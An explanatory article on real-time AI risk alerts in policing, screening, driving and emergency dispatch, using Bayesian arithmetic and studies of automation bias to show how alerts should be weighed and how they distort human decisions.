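# Real-time AI risk alerts and split-second human decisions

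## What a real-time risk overlay is and who works with one

A real-time risk overlay is a warning, score or highlight that a machine gives a person while they are deciding what to do. Examples include a coloured box around a face in a police officer's glasses, a red symbol that lights up on a windscreen when the gap to the car ahead closes too fast, and a frame that software draws around a dense shape in an X-rayed suitcase. A buzz on a phone also counts, although it isn't visual, if it arrives before the person decides. In most newer overlays, the software has learned its patterns from examples, which is what people usually mean by AI. Older ones apply a fixed rule, and users often cannot tell which kind they are using.

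Timing separates an overlay from a report. In December 2025 the police in Edmonton, Canada, began running face-matching software on the body cameras of up to 50 officers. The Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* put the watch list at about 7,000 people. The force said in a release carried by Municipal Information Network (2025) that the software would run in "Silent Mode", meaning that officers would get no alerts on duty and specially trained colleagues would review the footage later. Those colleagues were getting a report, because they could replay the clip, pull the file and ask someone else. The same match would have been an overlay if it had been sent to the officer while the person stood two metres away. The force said the eventual purpose was to make officers aware of people with safety flags, so the project is presumably heading towards an overlay.

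A machine that acts by itself does not need an overlay. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) summarises the standard scale for driving automation, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. At Levels 1 and 2 the human is driving, even with both feet off the pedals. At Level 3 the car drives but may signal the human to take over, and that signal is itself an overlay with a very short deadline. Levels 4 and 5 never require a human to step in, so no one needs to be warned.

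The person in between has a time budget, the seconds from the alert to the last moment when an action still helps. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people relied more on the machine's suggestion when they had little time to look at a case before it arrived, and followed it less blindly when they had enough time afterwards. It also cites a simulated cardiac emergency in which paramedics under high stress still carried out their well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their communication, recall of the case and overall performance got worse.

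### From sensor to action

Software that looks for guns on school security cameras is a clear example. *AI in School Security* (Igbonoba, 2025) describes how one supplier, the Maryland firm VOLT AI, runs it. A camera the school already owns sends its video to the software. Detection software of this kind typically scores how closely something in the picture resembles a weapon. If the score passes a set alert threshold, a clip goes to a human "validator" at the company, who watches the few seconds before and after and decides whether to alert school officials or the local authorities. That alert gives the exact location, and somebody then goes there. The firm's chief executive said the aim was to let validators make a "quick, split-second decision without making mistakes". Omnilert, a competitor, also offers validators, but lets a school monitor the alerts itself.

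When the software alerts someone to a real danger, that is a hit, and when it fails to, that is a miss. An alert without a danger is a false alarm. Nearly all of the time, there is no danger and no alert. The Robinson school district in Texas, a VOLT customer, has had alerts for a toy gun at a basketball game, a prop sword from the theatre and a color guard's rifle. The software was roughly right about the shapes, but these were false alarms because nobody was in danger. Whether anyone is in danger depends on the situation, which a camera picks up poorly. By VOLT's account of its process, a validator should also have reviewed each clip before the district received an alert.

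Lowering the threshold makes the system catch more guns but also mistake more umbrellas for guns, and raising it does the reverse. Only better software or a better camera angle reduces both kinds of error at once.

The remaining quantity is the base rate, which is how often the danger is present among all the cases the system watches. Two sets of London figures show how much it matters. The Metropolitan Police use live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list and alert nearby officers. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) credited the system with 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gave the force's own count of false alerts as 10 from more than three million faces, or 0.0003%. The British Transport Police then tried the technology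 at busy railway stations. The cameras there scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against such systems.

One in 330,000 is also 0.0003%. A single event is thin evidence for a rate, but taken at face value, the stations had the same false-alarm rate as the streets, and their only alert was wrong. The share of alerts that are right, called the predictive value, depends on how many wanted people walk past as well as on the software. There may have been few or no wanted people at the stations, or the system may have missed them. Neither set of figures can show which happened, because nobody counts the people on a watch list who pass without an alert.

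### Four kinds of work

The table compares the jobs in which people most often encounter overlays. The times are order-of-magnitude estimates because the time available varies from case to case.

| Work | Who sees the alert | Time to act | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Could the machine act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police: weapon detection | Remote validator, then school staff or police | Seconds to validate, minutes to arrive | An attack begins without warning | Armed officers confront someone holding a harmless object | It could lock doors or call the police, but not disarm anyone |
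| Police: face matching | Officer near the camera | Seconds, until the person has walked on | A wanted person leaves | An innocent person faces a stop or an arrest | No: someone has to make the stop |
| Bag and body screening | Screener at a monitor or guard at a gate | A few seconds, though the screener can stop the belt | A weapon gets in | A hand search and a slower queue | Partly: it can divert a bag |
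| Driving | Driver | One to a few seconds | A crash | Needless braking, or a driver who switches the warning off | Yes: many cars already brake by themselves |
| Emergency calls | Call-taker, with the caller on the line | Under a minute to a few minutes | Help comes late or not at all | An ambulance is away when someone else needs it | Technically yes, by dispatching a crew |
| Hospital triage | Nurse | Minutes | A very sick patient waits | Staff and a bed go to the wrong patient | Technically yes, by reordering the queue |

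Police use of live face matching in London is past the trial stage. In a later statement, the Metropolitan Police reported more than 2,100 arrests in all, and 12 false alerts in the previous year. It is less clear whether false alerts fall evenly across ethnic groups. Eight of the ten in the earlier count involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, but the force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on the share of passers-by who were black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in eighteen; if three in ten were, about one time in six hundred.

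School gun detection is also a product in daily use. By August 2025, VOLT's system was running in schools and universities across 12 US states. It cost the Robinson district $385 a year per camera stream. Ken Trump, a school-safety consultant interviewed by Igbonoba, described the market as largely unregulated and said schools should not be "the guinea pigs for the vendors".

Screening is the oldest of these jobs and the most orderly. The operator looks at an X-ray image of each bag, sometimes with a software-drawn frame on it, and either lets the bag through or takes it off the belt. Body screening at entrances is now similar. In a 2022 demonstration of the Evolv Express, a walk-through weapons detector, the screen showed a man passing between two sensors with an orange box over his hip, where he was wearing a weapon. The box marks where to look, but the guard still has to search the person.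 This work is more forgiving than a street stop because the person has already come to the checkpoint and expects to wait.

Drivers have no such pause. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres in the second a driver might take to work out what a chime means. Driving overlays are also by far the most widespread. Collision and blind-spot warnings are common, and many new cars come with windscreen displays. Some alerts concern the driver rather than the road. Kahn and colleagues note that when Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023, part of the remedy was a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent, to keep people attentive while the car steered. They also point out that nobody has to pass a test when such an update arrives. Drivers mostly learn what the warnings mean by driving.

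Outside the hospital, emergency medicine uses less AI than advertising suggests. Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians across the United States and described the use of AI in their work as still limited. Call-takers already use dispatch software all day, crews use data terminals in their vehicles, and researchers have built language-model tools for dispatch and triage. The clinicians thought AI could help with triage accuracy and coordination, but they worried about its reliability, their professional autonomy, and anything that would add a step while a patient was in front of them. Hospitals, by contrast, have for years run alerts in their record systems that score patients' vital signs and laboratory results for signs of sepsis.

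### What police officers see in their glasses

Smart glasses can make recordings, retrieve a record when an officer asks for one, or raise an alert unprompted. News coverage tends not to distinguish between these functions, but in most forces officers do not see alerts in the glasses, or do not yet.

China is the main exception. According to Gizmochina, which was relaying a police announcement, traffic police in Changsha wear glasses that display a vehicle's registration details, inspection status and past violations one or two seconds after they look at it. Officers in Tianjin also wear glasses on patrol. Their example in BCCCI's *Smart glasses upgrading police efficiency* (2026), a reprint from China Daily, is a benign lookup in which the glasses identified a lost elderly man who could not give his name. Chinascope's *Chinese Police Begin Using AI-Powered Smart Glasses* described an unverified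 social-media video of something closer to a true alert, with green frames around people and labels marking some pedestrians' expressions as "abnormal" beside their names and partial ID numbers.

The performance figures all come from the police, and they are inconsistent. One Tianjin officer, Sun Yinghua, gave the accuracy as over 95% in the China Daily article and as 99.5% in the version from the World Internet Conference (2026). The lower figure allows for up to ten times as many errors, and neither separates misses from false alarms. Tianjin's glasses reportedly return results in milliseconds, while traffic police in Haikou need up to 30 seconds from identification to alert. A 30-second delay is fine for a car at a checkpoint, but a car passing at 30 km/h would be 250 metres away by the time the alert arrived.

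Delhi's police announced AI-enabled smart glasses for the Republic Day parade in January 2026, with a database of around 65,000 people, according to Lokmat Times' *Delhi police to use AI-enabled smart glasses for Republic Day 2026 security*. A senior officer told Firstpost that a red box means a criminal record. A green box means only that the software found no match above its threshold in that database, so people in the database whom the software fails to recognise also get a green box. The officer was therefore wrong to say that green "clearly indicates that the person has no criminal involvement". The boxes may not appear in the lens, since the alert reaches officers on their phones according to *Republic Day 2026 security gets a high-tech upgrade*. These accounts describe the plan and give no results from the day. Later footage from a protest, in The News Minute's *Delhi Police’s AI surveillance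 network and why it’s under scrutiny*, showed Delhi officers wearing Meta's consumer glasses, in a case about the recording of demonstrators.

As far as the public record shows, American officers use smart glasses only to record. *DHS wants to build AI smart glasses using the facial recognition tech* (Gioino, 2026) reported that observers had seen Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents in Meta glasses in at least six states. Agents match faces on a phone, through an app called Mobile Fortify, which they had used more than 100,000 times between June 2025 and January 2026, according to a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago. Glasses with live identification are still only proposed, in a budget request for $7.5 million for a wider programme that includes prototypes, with delivery due in September 2027. A spokesperson for the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said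 it had committed no federal funds, and an ICE official told a conference that the agency had been "toying with the idea", FedScoop reported. Of two Florida sheriff's offices that bought Meta glasses, one told Miami New Times for *Florida cops are quietly using Meta smart glasses* that its technicians use them to show each other faulty equipment, and the other would not say how it uses them. In November 2026, R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026) still called real-time biometric scanning from body cameras limited and controversial.

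### Which changes are wanted

An alert is meant to change what somebody does. If officers in London stopped the same people with the cameras as without them, the system would be a waste of money. Finding that people behave differently when an overlay is running therefore settles very little, although critics and vendors both like to cite such findings. Suppose a guard sees an orange box over a man's hip. The alert has changed the guard's decision whether the guard asks the man to step aside or draws a gun. The same box may well be enough evidence to justify the request but far too little to justify drawing the gun, and the guard has a few seconds to judge how much it justifies.

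## What one alert is worth, and when it distorts a decision

How much an orange box over a man's hip justifies depends on how common weapons are at that entrance, how often the box appears over a real weapon, and how often it appears over something else. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, combines these. It is easiest to use with odds, which set the chance that something is true against the chance that it is false, so that a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4:

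$$\frac{P(\text{danger}\mid\text{alert})}{P(\text{no danger}\mid\text{alert})}=\frac{P(\text{danger})}{P(\text{no danger})}\times\frac{P(\text{alert}\mid\text{danger})}{P(\text{alert}\mid\text{no danger})}$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which is the base rate expressed as odds. The second factor, the likelihood ratio, is the weight of the alert. It depends on the detector's sensitivity (the share of real dangers that set it off) and specificity (the share of harmless cases in which it stays silent), and equals the sensitivity divided by one minus the specificity. An alert from a given detector has roughly the same weight at every doorway, but the prior odds vary.

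### One alert and one silence in Copenhagen

Emergency calls make a good worked example because a national registry later records who was in cardiac arrest. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, ran software from the Danish company Corti on recordings of calls that Copenhagen's dispatch centre took in 2014. The software is old now, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector. After exclusions, such as calls in which someone had already started resuscitation, 108,607 calls remained, of which 918 concerned a cardiac arrest. The software had a sensitivity of 84.1% and a specificity of 97.3%.

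Before anyone on the line has spoken, the odds of an arrest are 918 to 107,689, or about 1 to 117. An alert multiplies those odds by 0.841 divided by 0.027, or about 31, which raises them to 31 to 117, a probability of 21%. Counting calls gives the same answer. The software issued alerts for 772 arrests and about 2,900 other calls, so roughly one alert in five was right.

The absence of an alert is also evidence. Its weight is the share of arrests the software missed (0.159) divided by the share of other calls on which it stayed silent (0.973), or about 0.16. This lowers the chance of an arrest from 1 in 118 to about 1 in 720. An alert multiplies the odds of an arrest by about 31, while silence divides them by only about 6. The chance of an arrest after silence is low mostly because arrests were rare to begin with.

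The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, had handled the same calls without the software, so the same sums work for them.

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.1% | 72.5% |
| Specificity | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| Arrests recognised, of 918 | 772 | 665 |
| False alarms (approximate) | 2,900 | 1,300 |
| Weight of a "yes" | 31 | 60 |
| Chance of an arrest after a "yes" | 21% | 33% |
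| Weight of a "no" | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Chance of an arrest after a "no" | 1 in 720 | 1 in 420 |

A dispatcher's "yes" was about twice as strong as evidence of an arrest as an alert from the software, but the absence of an alert was stronger evidence against an arrest than a dispatcher's "no". Relying on the software instead of the dispatchers would have found 107 more arrests but caused about 1,600 more false alarms, or about 15 for each extra arrest.

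A small difference in specificity can greatly change how often a suspicion of cardiac arrest is right. In *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, English call handlers had a sensitivity of 72.8%, almost the same as the Danes, but a specificity of 99.4% instead of 98.8%. They recognised 134 arrests and raised 74 false alarms, so nearly two in three of their suspicions were right, compared with one in three in Copenhagen. The comparison is loose because the English researchers estimated specificity only among incidents with the same dispatch codes as the arrests, where arrests were also somewhat more common.

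The Copenhagen accuracy figures, 84.1% and 97.3%, are based on whole calls. The software's final classification came at the end of each recording, after the dispatcher's time budget had run out. It did tend to recognise arrests sooner than the dispatchers, after a median of 44 seconds against 54, but those accuracy figures don't show how accurate it was at that point. A live alert has to be based on less speech, and could well be less accurate.

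### Why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

An alert is more likely to be right than wrong only if its weight exceeds the odds against the danger. In Copenhagen the odds against were 117 to 1 and the weight was 31. For half its alerts to be right, the software would have needed a specificity of about 99.3% at the same sensitivity.

The share of alerts that are right depends on how common real danger is where the software is used. Where one case in ten is a real danger, 78% of alerts are right. With the same software working equally well, the figure falls to 3% at one in a thousand and 0.3%, or about one alert in 320, at one in ten thousand. This may explain why face matching produced no correct alerts at London's railway stations.

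People are bad at judging how likely an alert is to be correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) repeats a well-known example from breast screening. If 1% of a group have cancer and mammography has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, only about 7% of those who test positive have cancer. Many people, including physicians, estimate that chance at close to the sensitivity, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. A guard who hears that a detector "catches 84% of weapons" and concludes that a flagged visitor is 84% likely to be armed has made the same mistake.

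Software can also get the base rate wrong if its developers train it on examples in which the danger is unusually common. In an online experiment, von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with help from one of two models, one of them trained on data with too many dengue cases. That model made it harder for people to judge when to rely on the advice, and its bias and their base-rate neglect reinforced each other. The experiment shows that the two errors can compound, but because the sample was small and the patients were fictitious, it is weak evidence of how much they do so at work.

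### Where to set the threshold

The best alert threshold depends on the base rate and on what each kind of error costs. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $H$ the hit rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate at a given threshold, $C_M$ the cost of a miss and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per case is then

$$\pi\,(1-H)\,C_M+(1-\pi)\,F\,C_F$$

Lowering the threshold slightly adds the cases that scored just below it. If the chance of danger in those cases is $p$, adding them saves $p\,C_M$ and costs $(1-p)\,C_F$. The designer should keep lowering the threshold until the two are equal, which means alerting whenever

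$$\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{C_F}{C_M},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \text{weight of the score}>\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses the same condition for a radiologist deciding whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

If missing an arrest is as bad as 20 false alarms, the software should alert once the odds of an arrest reach 1 to 20, a probability just under 5%. At Copenhagen's base rate, that means alerting on any call whose score has a weight above about 6. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, a weight of 1.2 is enough, and almost any hint of an arrest should set off the alert. So a low predictive value does not by itself show that the threshold is badly set. If arrests become ten times rarer and the relative harm of misses and false alarms stays the same, the required weight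 goes up tenfold, so a threshold that suits one site can be badly wrong at another.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it. Asking the caller "is he breathing?" takes seconds, but sending an ambulance takes it away from someone else. Blomberg and colleagues therefore recommended using the software to prompt the dispatcher to check breathing and consciousness, and argued against letting it dispatch ambulances by itself.

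The formula also overstates the value of an alert when a competent person is already doing the job, because it counts every hit as a miss avoided. The dispatchers had recognised 655 of the software's 772 arrests without help. The software raised about 4 false alarms per arrest if we count all 772, but about 25 if we count only the 117 that the dispatchers missed. Recognising the other 655 sooner is worth something too, so the fair figure is somewhere between. The formula also assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, which is no longer true once people start to ignore alerts.

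### What counts as distortion

The person who sees the alert usually has evidence of their own: a bulge in a coat, a caller's tone of voice. An ideal observer, meaning an imaginary person who makes no mistakes in weighing evidence, would multiply it all together:

$$\text{final odds}=\text{prior odds}\times\text{weight of own evidence}\times\text{weight of the alert, given that evidence}$$

The ideal observer then acts if the final odds exceed the ratio of costs. An alert distorts a decision when it leads the person to choose a different action from the ideal observer, given the same evidence, alert and costs. This can happen because the person gives the alert too much or too little weight, or counts it twice.

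In a hypothetical call, a woman reports that her husband has collapsed and is "snoring". The dispatcher's own reading of this has a weight of 10 and is independent of the software's. The alert's weight comes from the Copenhagen data, and the other numbers are invented.

| What the dispatcher does with the alert | Calculation of the odds | Chance of an arrest |
|---|---|---|
| There is no alert | 10 ÷ 117 | 8% |
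| Weighs it correctly | 10 × 31 ÷ 117 | 73% |
| Overweights it (31 to the power 1.5) | 10 × 174 ÷ 117 | 94% |
| Underweights it (31 to the power 0.5) | 10 × 5.6 ÷ 117 | 32% |
| Weighs it correctly, but now hears the snoring as dying gasps | 30 × 31 ÷ 117 | 89% |

Whether a wrong belief leads to a wrong decision depends on how high the probability must be for the action to be worthwhile. If asking about breathing is worthwhile at a 5% chance, every dispatcher in the table should ask, and the errors do no harm. If a step is worthwhile only above 50%, the dispatcher who underweights the alert wrongly holds back. If the threshold is 80%, the dispatchers at 89% and 94% wrongly go ahead.

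The problem in the last row is the hardest to detect. The alert changes what the dispatcher hears, so the dispatcher counts it twice, once as an alert and again as what seems to be their own evidence. If the alert instead makes the dispatcher ask another question, the answer is new evidence and should count. The dispatcher will sound equally sure in either case. Experiments on police decisions to shoot try to separate the two using models of how evidence accumulates over time.

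Counting twice can also happen when perception is unaffected, because the person and the machine have looked at the same thing. Say a Copenhagen dispatcher has listened to a call and concluded that it is not an arrest, so that the chance is 1 in 420, and then the software raises an alert. Multiplying by 31 gives about 7%. But the software caught only 117 of the 253 arrests that dispatchers missed, while it caught 655 of the 665 they recognised. For a call the dispatcher has dismissed, then, its hit rate is 46% instead of 84%. If its false alarms fell evenly across such calls, the alert's weight is about 17 and the right answer is 4%. (If many of its false alarms were on calls that had fooled the dispatchers as well, the answer is closer to 7%.)

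The overlap is unsurprising, since the software analyses a conversation that the dispatcher steers, and the answer to a question nobody asks is available to neither. Dispatchers had asked about consciousness in 87% of the calls that only the software recognised, compared with 96% of those they recognised themselves.

Underweighting an alert is safer than overweighting it. Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone who weighs their own evidence correctly but underweights the machine is never worse off for having it. Their belief moves in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever the machine changes their decision, it would have changed the ideal observer's too. Overweighting can leave a person worse off, because a weak alert can push them past a threshold the ideal observer would not have crossed.

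Ignoring an overlap can even move a person's estimate in the wrong direction. Imagine a radiologist who looks at an X-ray and puts the chance of an abnormality at 60%. Software working from the same image puts it at 30%, in a population where 10% of patients have the condition. The software's 30% should lower the radiologist's estimate, because if the radiologist were right, the software would probably have shown a higher number. A radiologist who treats the two readings as independent evidence raises the estimate instead, because 30% is above the base rate.

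### A wrong alert that was right to follow

A good definition of distortion should not include every decision that turns out badly. Suppose the software raises an alert, the dispatcher has heard nothing that suggests or rules out a cardiac arrest, and she has the caller kneel down and check for breathing. The man has fainted and soon comes round, so the alert was wrong. She was still right to follow it, because there was a 21% chance of an arrest and the check would take perhaps 15 seconds. The alert did not distort her decision, since the ideal observer would have done the same.

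Appropriate reliance is usually defined as following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, which leads to the opposite conclusion. By that standard, a dispatcher who checks on every alert relies inappropriately four times out of five. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and object that nobody can apply it until the outcome is known. In their example, a machine gives a bank identical advice on two identical loan applications. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so the bank's reliance was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the two apart beforehand. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means that people follow the machine when they should expect it to do better than they would.

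Distortion, as defined here, depends on the strategy behind a decision, so a decision can be distorted even when everything goes well. If a guard draws a gun because of an orange box and the visitor turns out to be armed, the decision was still distorted, and the guard was right by luck.

The weak point of any strategy-graded standard is deciding what the ideal observer knows. Fok and Weld list several possibilities, including the machine's past performance, the details of the case and the direction of the advice (some machines are rarely wrong when they raise an alarm but often wrong when they don't). The dispatcher may never have heard the 21% figure. If the supplier told her only that the software catches 84% of arrests, and she treats each alert as 84% certain, she is making a reasoning error, but she was also poorly briefed. It still seems best to call her decision distorted and to treat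 blame separately. Agarwal and colleagues similarly measure how far radiologists depart from the ideal observer, without taking a position on whether the cause is faulty reasoning or mistaken beliefs about the machine.

### How researchers measure it

Most experiments record a person's judgement, show the machine's advice and let the person revise. Cases in which the two already agree reveal little, since nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine or simply held the same view. That leaves the disagreements in which one side was right:

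| First judgement | Machine | Person switches | Person stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on the AI | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Researchers calculate a rate from each row. Relative AI reliance is the share of top-row cases in which the person switches, and relative self-reliance is the share of bottom-row cases in which the person stays. Ideally both would be 100%, but that standard is again based on outcomes and usually can't be met.

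When the judgement is a number, such as a probability, researchers can use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

A weight of zero means the person ignored the machine's number, and a weight of one means they adopted it. The right weight depends on how good the person and the machine each are and how much their evidence overlaps, so 0.3 may be too much in one job and too little in another.

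*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review by Raees and Papangelis, found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Twenty used the two-step procedure, and 20 used lay people or crowd workers. Both facts limit what we can learn from these studies about split-second work. An officer with two seconds has no time to record a first judgement. Asking for one would also change the task, because committing to a view before seeing the alert is a way of resisting it.

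Randomly showing or hiding the alert avoids the problem, because the researcher can compare decisions made with and without it and nobody has to answer twice. Blomberg and his team later randomised alerts this way on live emergency calls, in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021). This method measures the alert's average effect but cannot by itself show which individual decisions the alert changed. To get around this, Agarwal and colleagues had 33 of their radiologists each read the same 60 patient cases with and without the AI, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers.

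Researchers also need to separate how often people follow a machine from how well they choose when to follow it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this by comparing the real person with a perfectly rational decision-maker who accepts the machine's advice equally often, but in the best cases. The amount by which the real person does worse is the loss from following the advice in the wrong cases. The loss from following it too often or too rarely is how much better the rational decision-maker would do if free to choose how often to accept it.

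They applied this to an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that people relied on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but nearly all of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust it less would not have addressed the main problem.

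### What average accuracy conceals

Accuracy is a nearly useless measure when the danger is rare. The Copenhagen software classified 97.2% of calls correctly, and the dispatchers 98.6%. A program that never raised an alert would have been right on 99.2% of calls but missed all 918 cardiac arrests.

Where accuracy is informative, it can still rise for reasons that have little to do with judgement. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models the accuracy of a person with an AI adviser as

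$$h\,m+h\,(1-m)(1-w)+(1-h)\,m\,r$$

Here $h$ is how often the person alone is right and $m$ how often the machine is. The person accepts a share $r$ of the machine's advice when it is right and they are wrong, and a share $w$ when it is wrong and they are right. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time and the machine 85%. If the person accepts half of the good advice and 30% of the bad, they will be right about 80% of the time. Copying the machine every time would give 85%, even if the person could not spot any of its mistakes. Accepting all of the good advice and none of the bad would give 95.5%. The formula assumes that the person's errors are independent of the machine's, which was not true of the Danish dispatchers and their software, so the real maximum is usually lower.

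The same thing happens with measures of reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9% when the researchers added explanations and broke the AI's advice down by type of input. The gain came from people following the AI more often, so it doesn't show that their judgement improved. They followed the AI measurably more when it was right, but there was no detectable difference in how they handled its errors. With a less accurate AI, the same change in behaviour could have lowered the score.

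AI predictions can also make some decisions worse without lowering average performance. Agarwal and colleagues tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays, randomly showing or hiding an AI's predictions, and scored their estimates against the pooled opinion of five specialists. The AI alone did better than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates towards it but left their average performance unchanged. The radiologists did better with the predictions when the AI predicted with high confidence that a patient did not have a condition, but worse when its prediction was uncertain or when they had themselves been confident that nothing was wrong.

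Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights behind these results, on a scale where 1 is the weight the ideal observer would use. The radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own evidence 0.88, and they treated the two as independent although both came largely from the same image. Underweighting alone could not have made anyone worse off, so the harm probably came from counting the shared evidence twice. The radiologists were experts who took nearly three minutes per patient with no time limit. The finding that an average effect of zero can hide both gains and losses should also apply to faster work, but the weights may not, because people tend to rely more on a machine when time is short.

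## Automation bias: following a wrong alert

Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves, or checking less because the output is there. Agarwal's radiologists made the opposite error and gave the machine too little weight. Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission is acting on a wrong alert, as when a guard draws a gun because software mistook a phone for a pistol. An error of omission is failing to act because no alert came, as when a bag screener passes a knife because the software drew no frame around it.

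Automation bias differs from trust, which is an attitude. A pilot can trust an instrument and still check it. It also differs from complacency, which is a drop in attention after watching a system work well for a long time. Complacency can cause errors of omission, but it describes how a person watches rather than what they decide. Anchoring is broader than automation bias. It is the tendency of estimates to shift toward a number seen earlier, even if the number is irrelevant and no machine is involved.

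Automation bias is hardest to tell apart from reasonable deference to a more accurate system. In the case where the caller checked a man who had only fainted, the dispatcher followed a wrong alert but showed no automation bias. To establish automation bias, researchers have to show that the person had, or could easily have got, evidence that should have stopped them from following the alert.

### Students in a simulated cockpit

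The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, when cockpit computers were taking over fault detection as well as navigation. The aviation industry had automated cockpits largely to reduce human error, but Mosier and Skitka suspected that automation was also causing new errors.

*Automation*, Skitka's 1998 report to NASA, described an experiment with 80 students. Each student flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge went into the red, the student had 10 seconds to press a button before the gauge reset. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced such events and displayed what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times. Skitka had told the students that the aid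 was imperfect but that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The students knew they could check each case by looking at the right gauge, so this is unusually clear evidence of automation bias. Over all 100 events, though, the aided students gave more correct responses, 88.7 against 83.7.

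### Pathologists with ten seconds to look

Most jobs have no gauge that is always right. Pathologists estimate by eye what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, and they often disagree. The percentage matters because a genetic test needs enough tumour DNA to work. Direct sequencing, one common method, needs at least 25% tumour cells.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 experts, 25 of them qualified pathologists, to make this estimate for 20 images. At least two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. The estimates on the screen came from a real AI, which was very accurate on about half the images and often badly wrong on the rest.

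| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = ignored it, 1 = adopted its figure) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The experts were more accurate with the AI, and the improvement was statistically significant. But everyone did the unaided round first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

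Rosbach and her team counted a case as automation bias when an expert first placed a sample on the correct side of the 25% line, the AI placed it on the wrong side, and the expert's second estimate was also on the wrong side. They found 38 such cases among the 560 estimates made with the AI, or about 7%, which is in line with the 6% to 11% that an older review found in other medical fields.

The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those for which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong to begin with. Among correct judgements followed by wrong advice, the share overturned must have been higher. But some of the 38 changes might have happened without any advice, since somebody who says 24% one week may say 27% two weeks later. No group estimated twice without the AI, so nobody knows how many.

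The experts switched from a wrong judgement to a right one in line with the AI in only 29 cases. Their switches towards the AI therefore did slightly more harm than good when they judged whether a sample had enough tumour cells for the test, even though their average error went down.

The effect can look much larger when researchers count only the cases with wrong advice, as a study of mammograms shows. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Few hospitals would keep software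 that was wrong 30% of the time, so these results show how far wrong suggestions can sway experts but are weak evidence of how often that happens at work.

### Why the errors grew but did not multiply

Under the countdown, wrong advice overturned no more of the pathologists' correct judgements than before, but the resulting errors were larger. The way Rosbach and colleagues counted partly explains this. They counted a judgement as overturned if the estimate crossed the 25% line, so an estimate that moved further past the line made the error larger without adding to the count.

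Suppose the true figure is 15%, an expert's own estimate is also 15%, and the AI's figure is 60%. An expert who moves 0.48 of the way towards the AI's figure ends at about 37%, and one who moves 0.54 of the way ends at about 39%. Both are on the wrong side of the line, so each counts as one overturned judgement, but the second error is larger. The extra reliance changes the count only when the expert would otherwise have stopped just short of the line. If the AI's figure were 35%, the same two experts would end at 24.6% and 25.8%, and only the second would be on the wrong side.

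Rosbach and colleagues give two further reasons why the count may not have risen. They had few cases to compare, and a countdown on a single image is unlike the usual pressure in a pathology department, which comes from a backlog of specimens.

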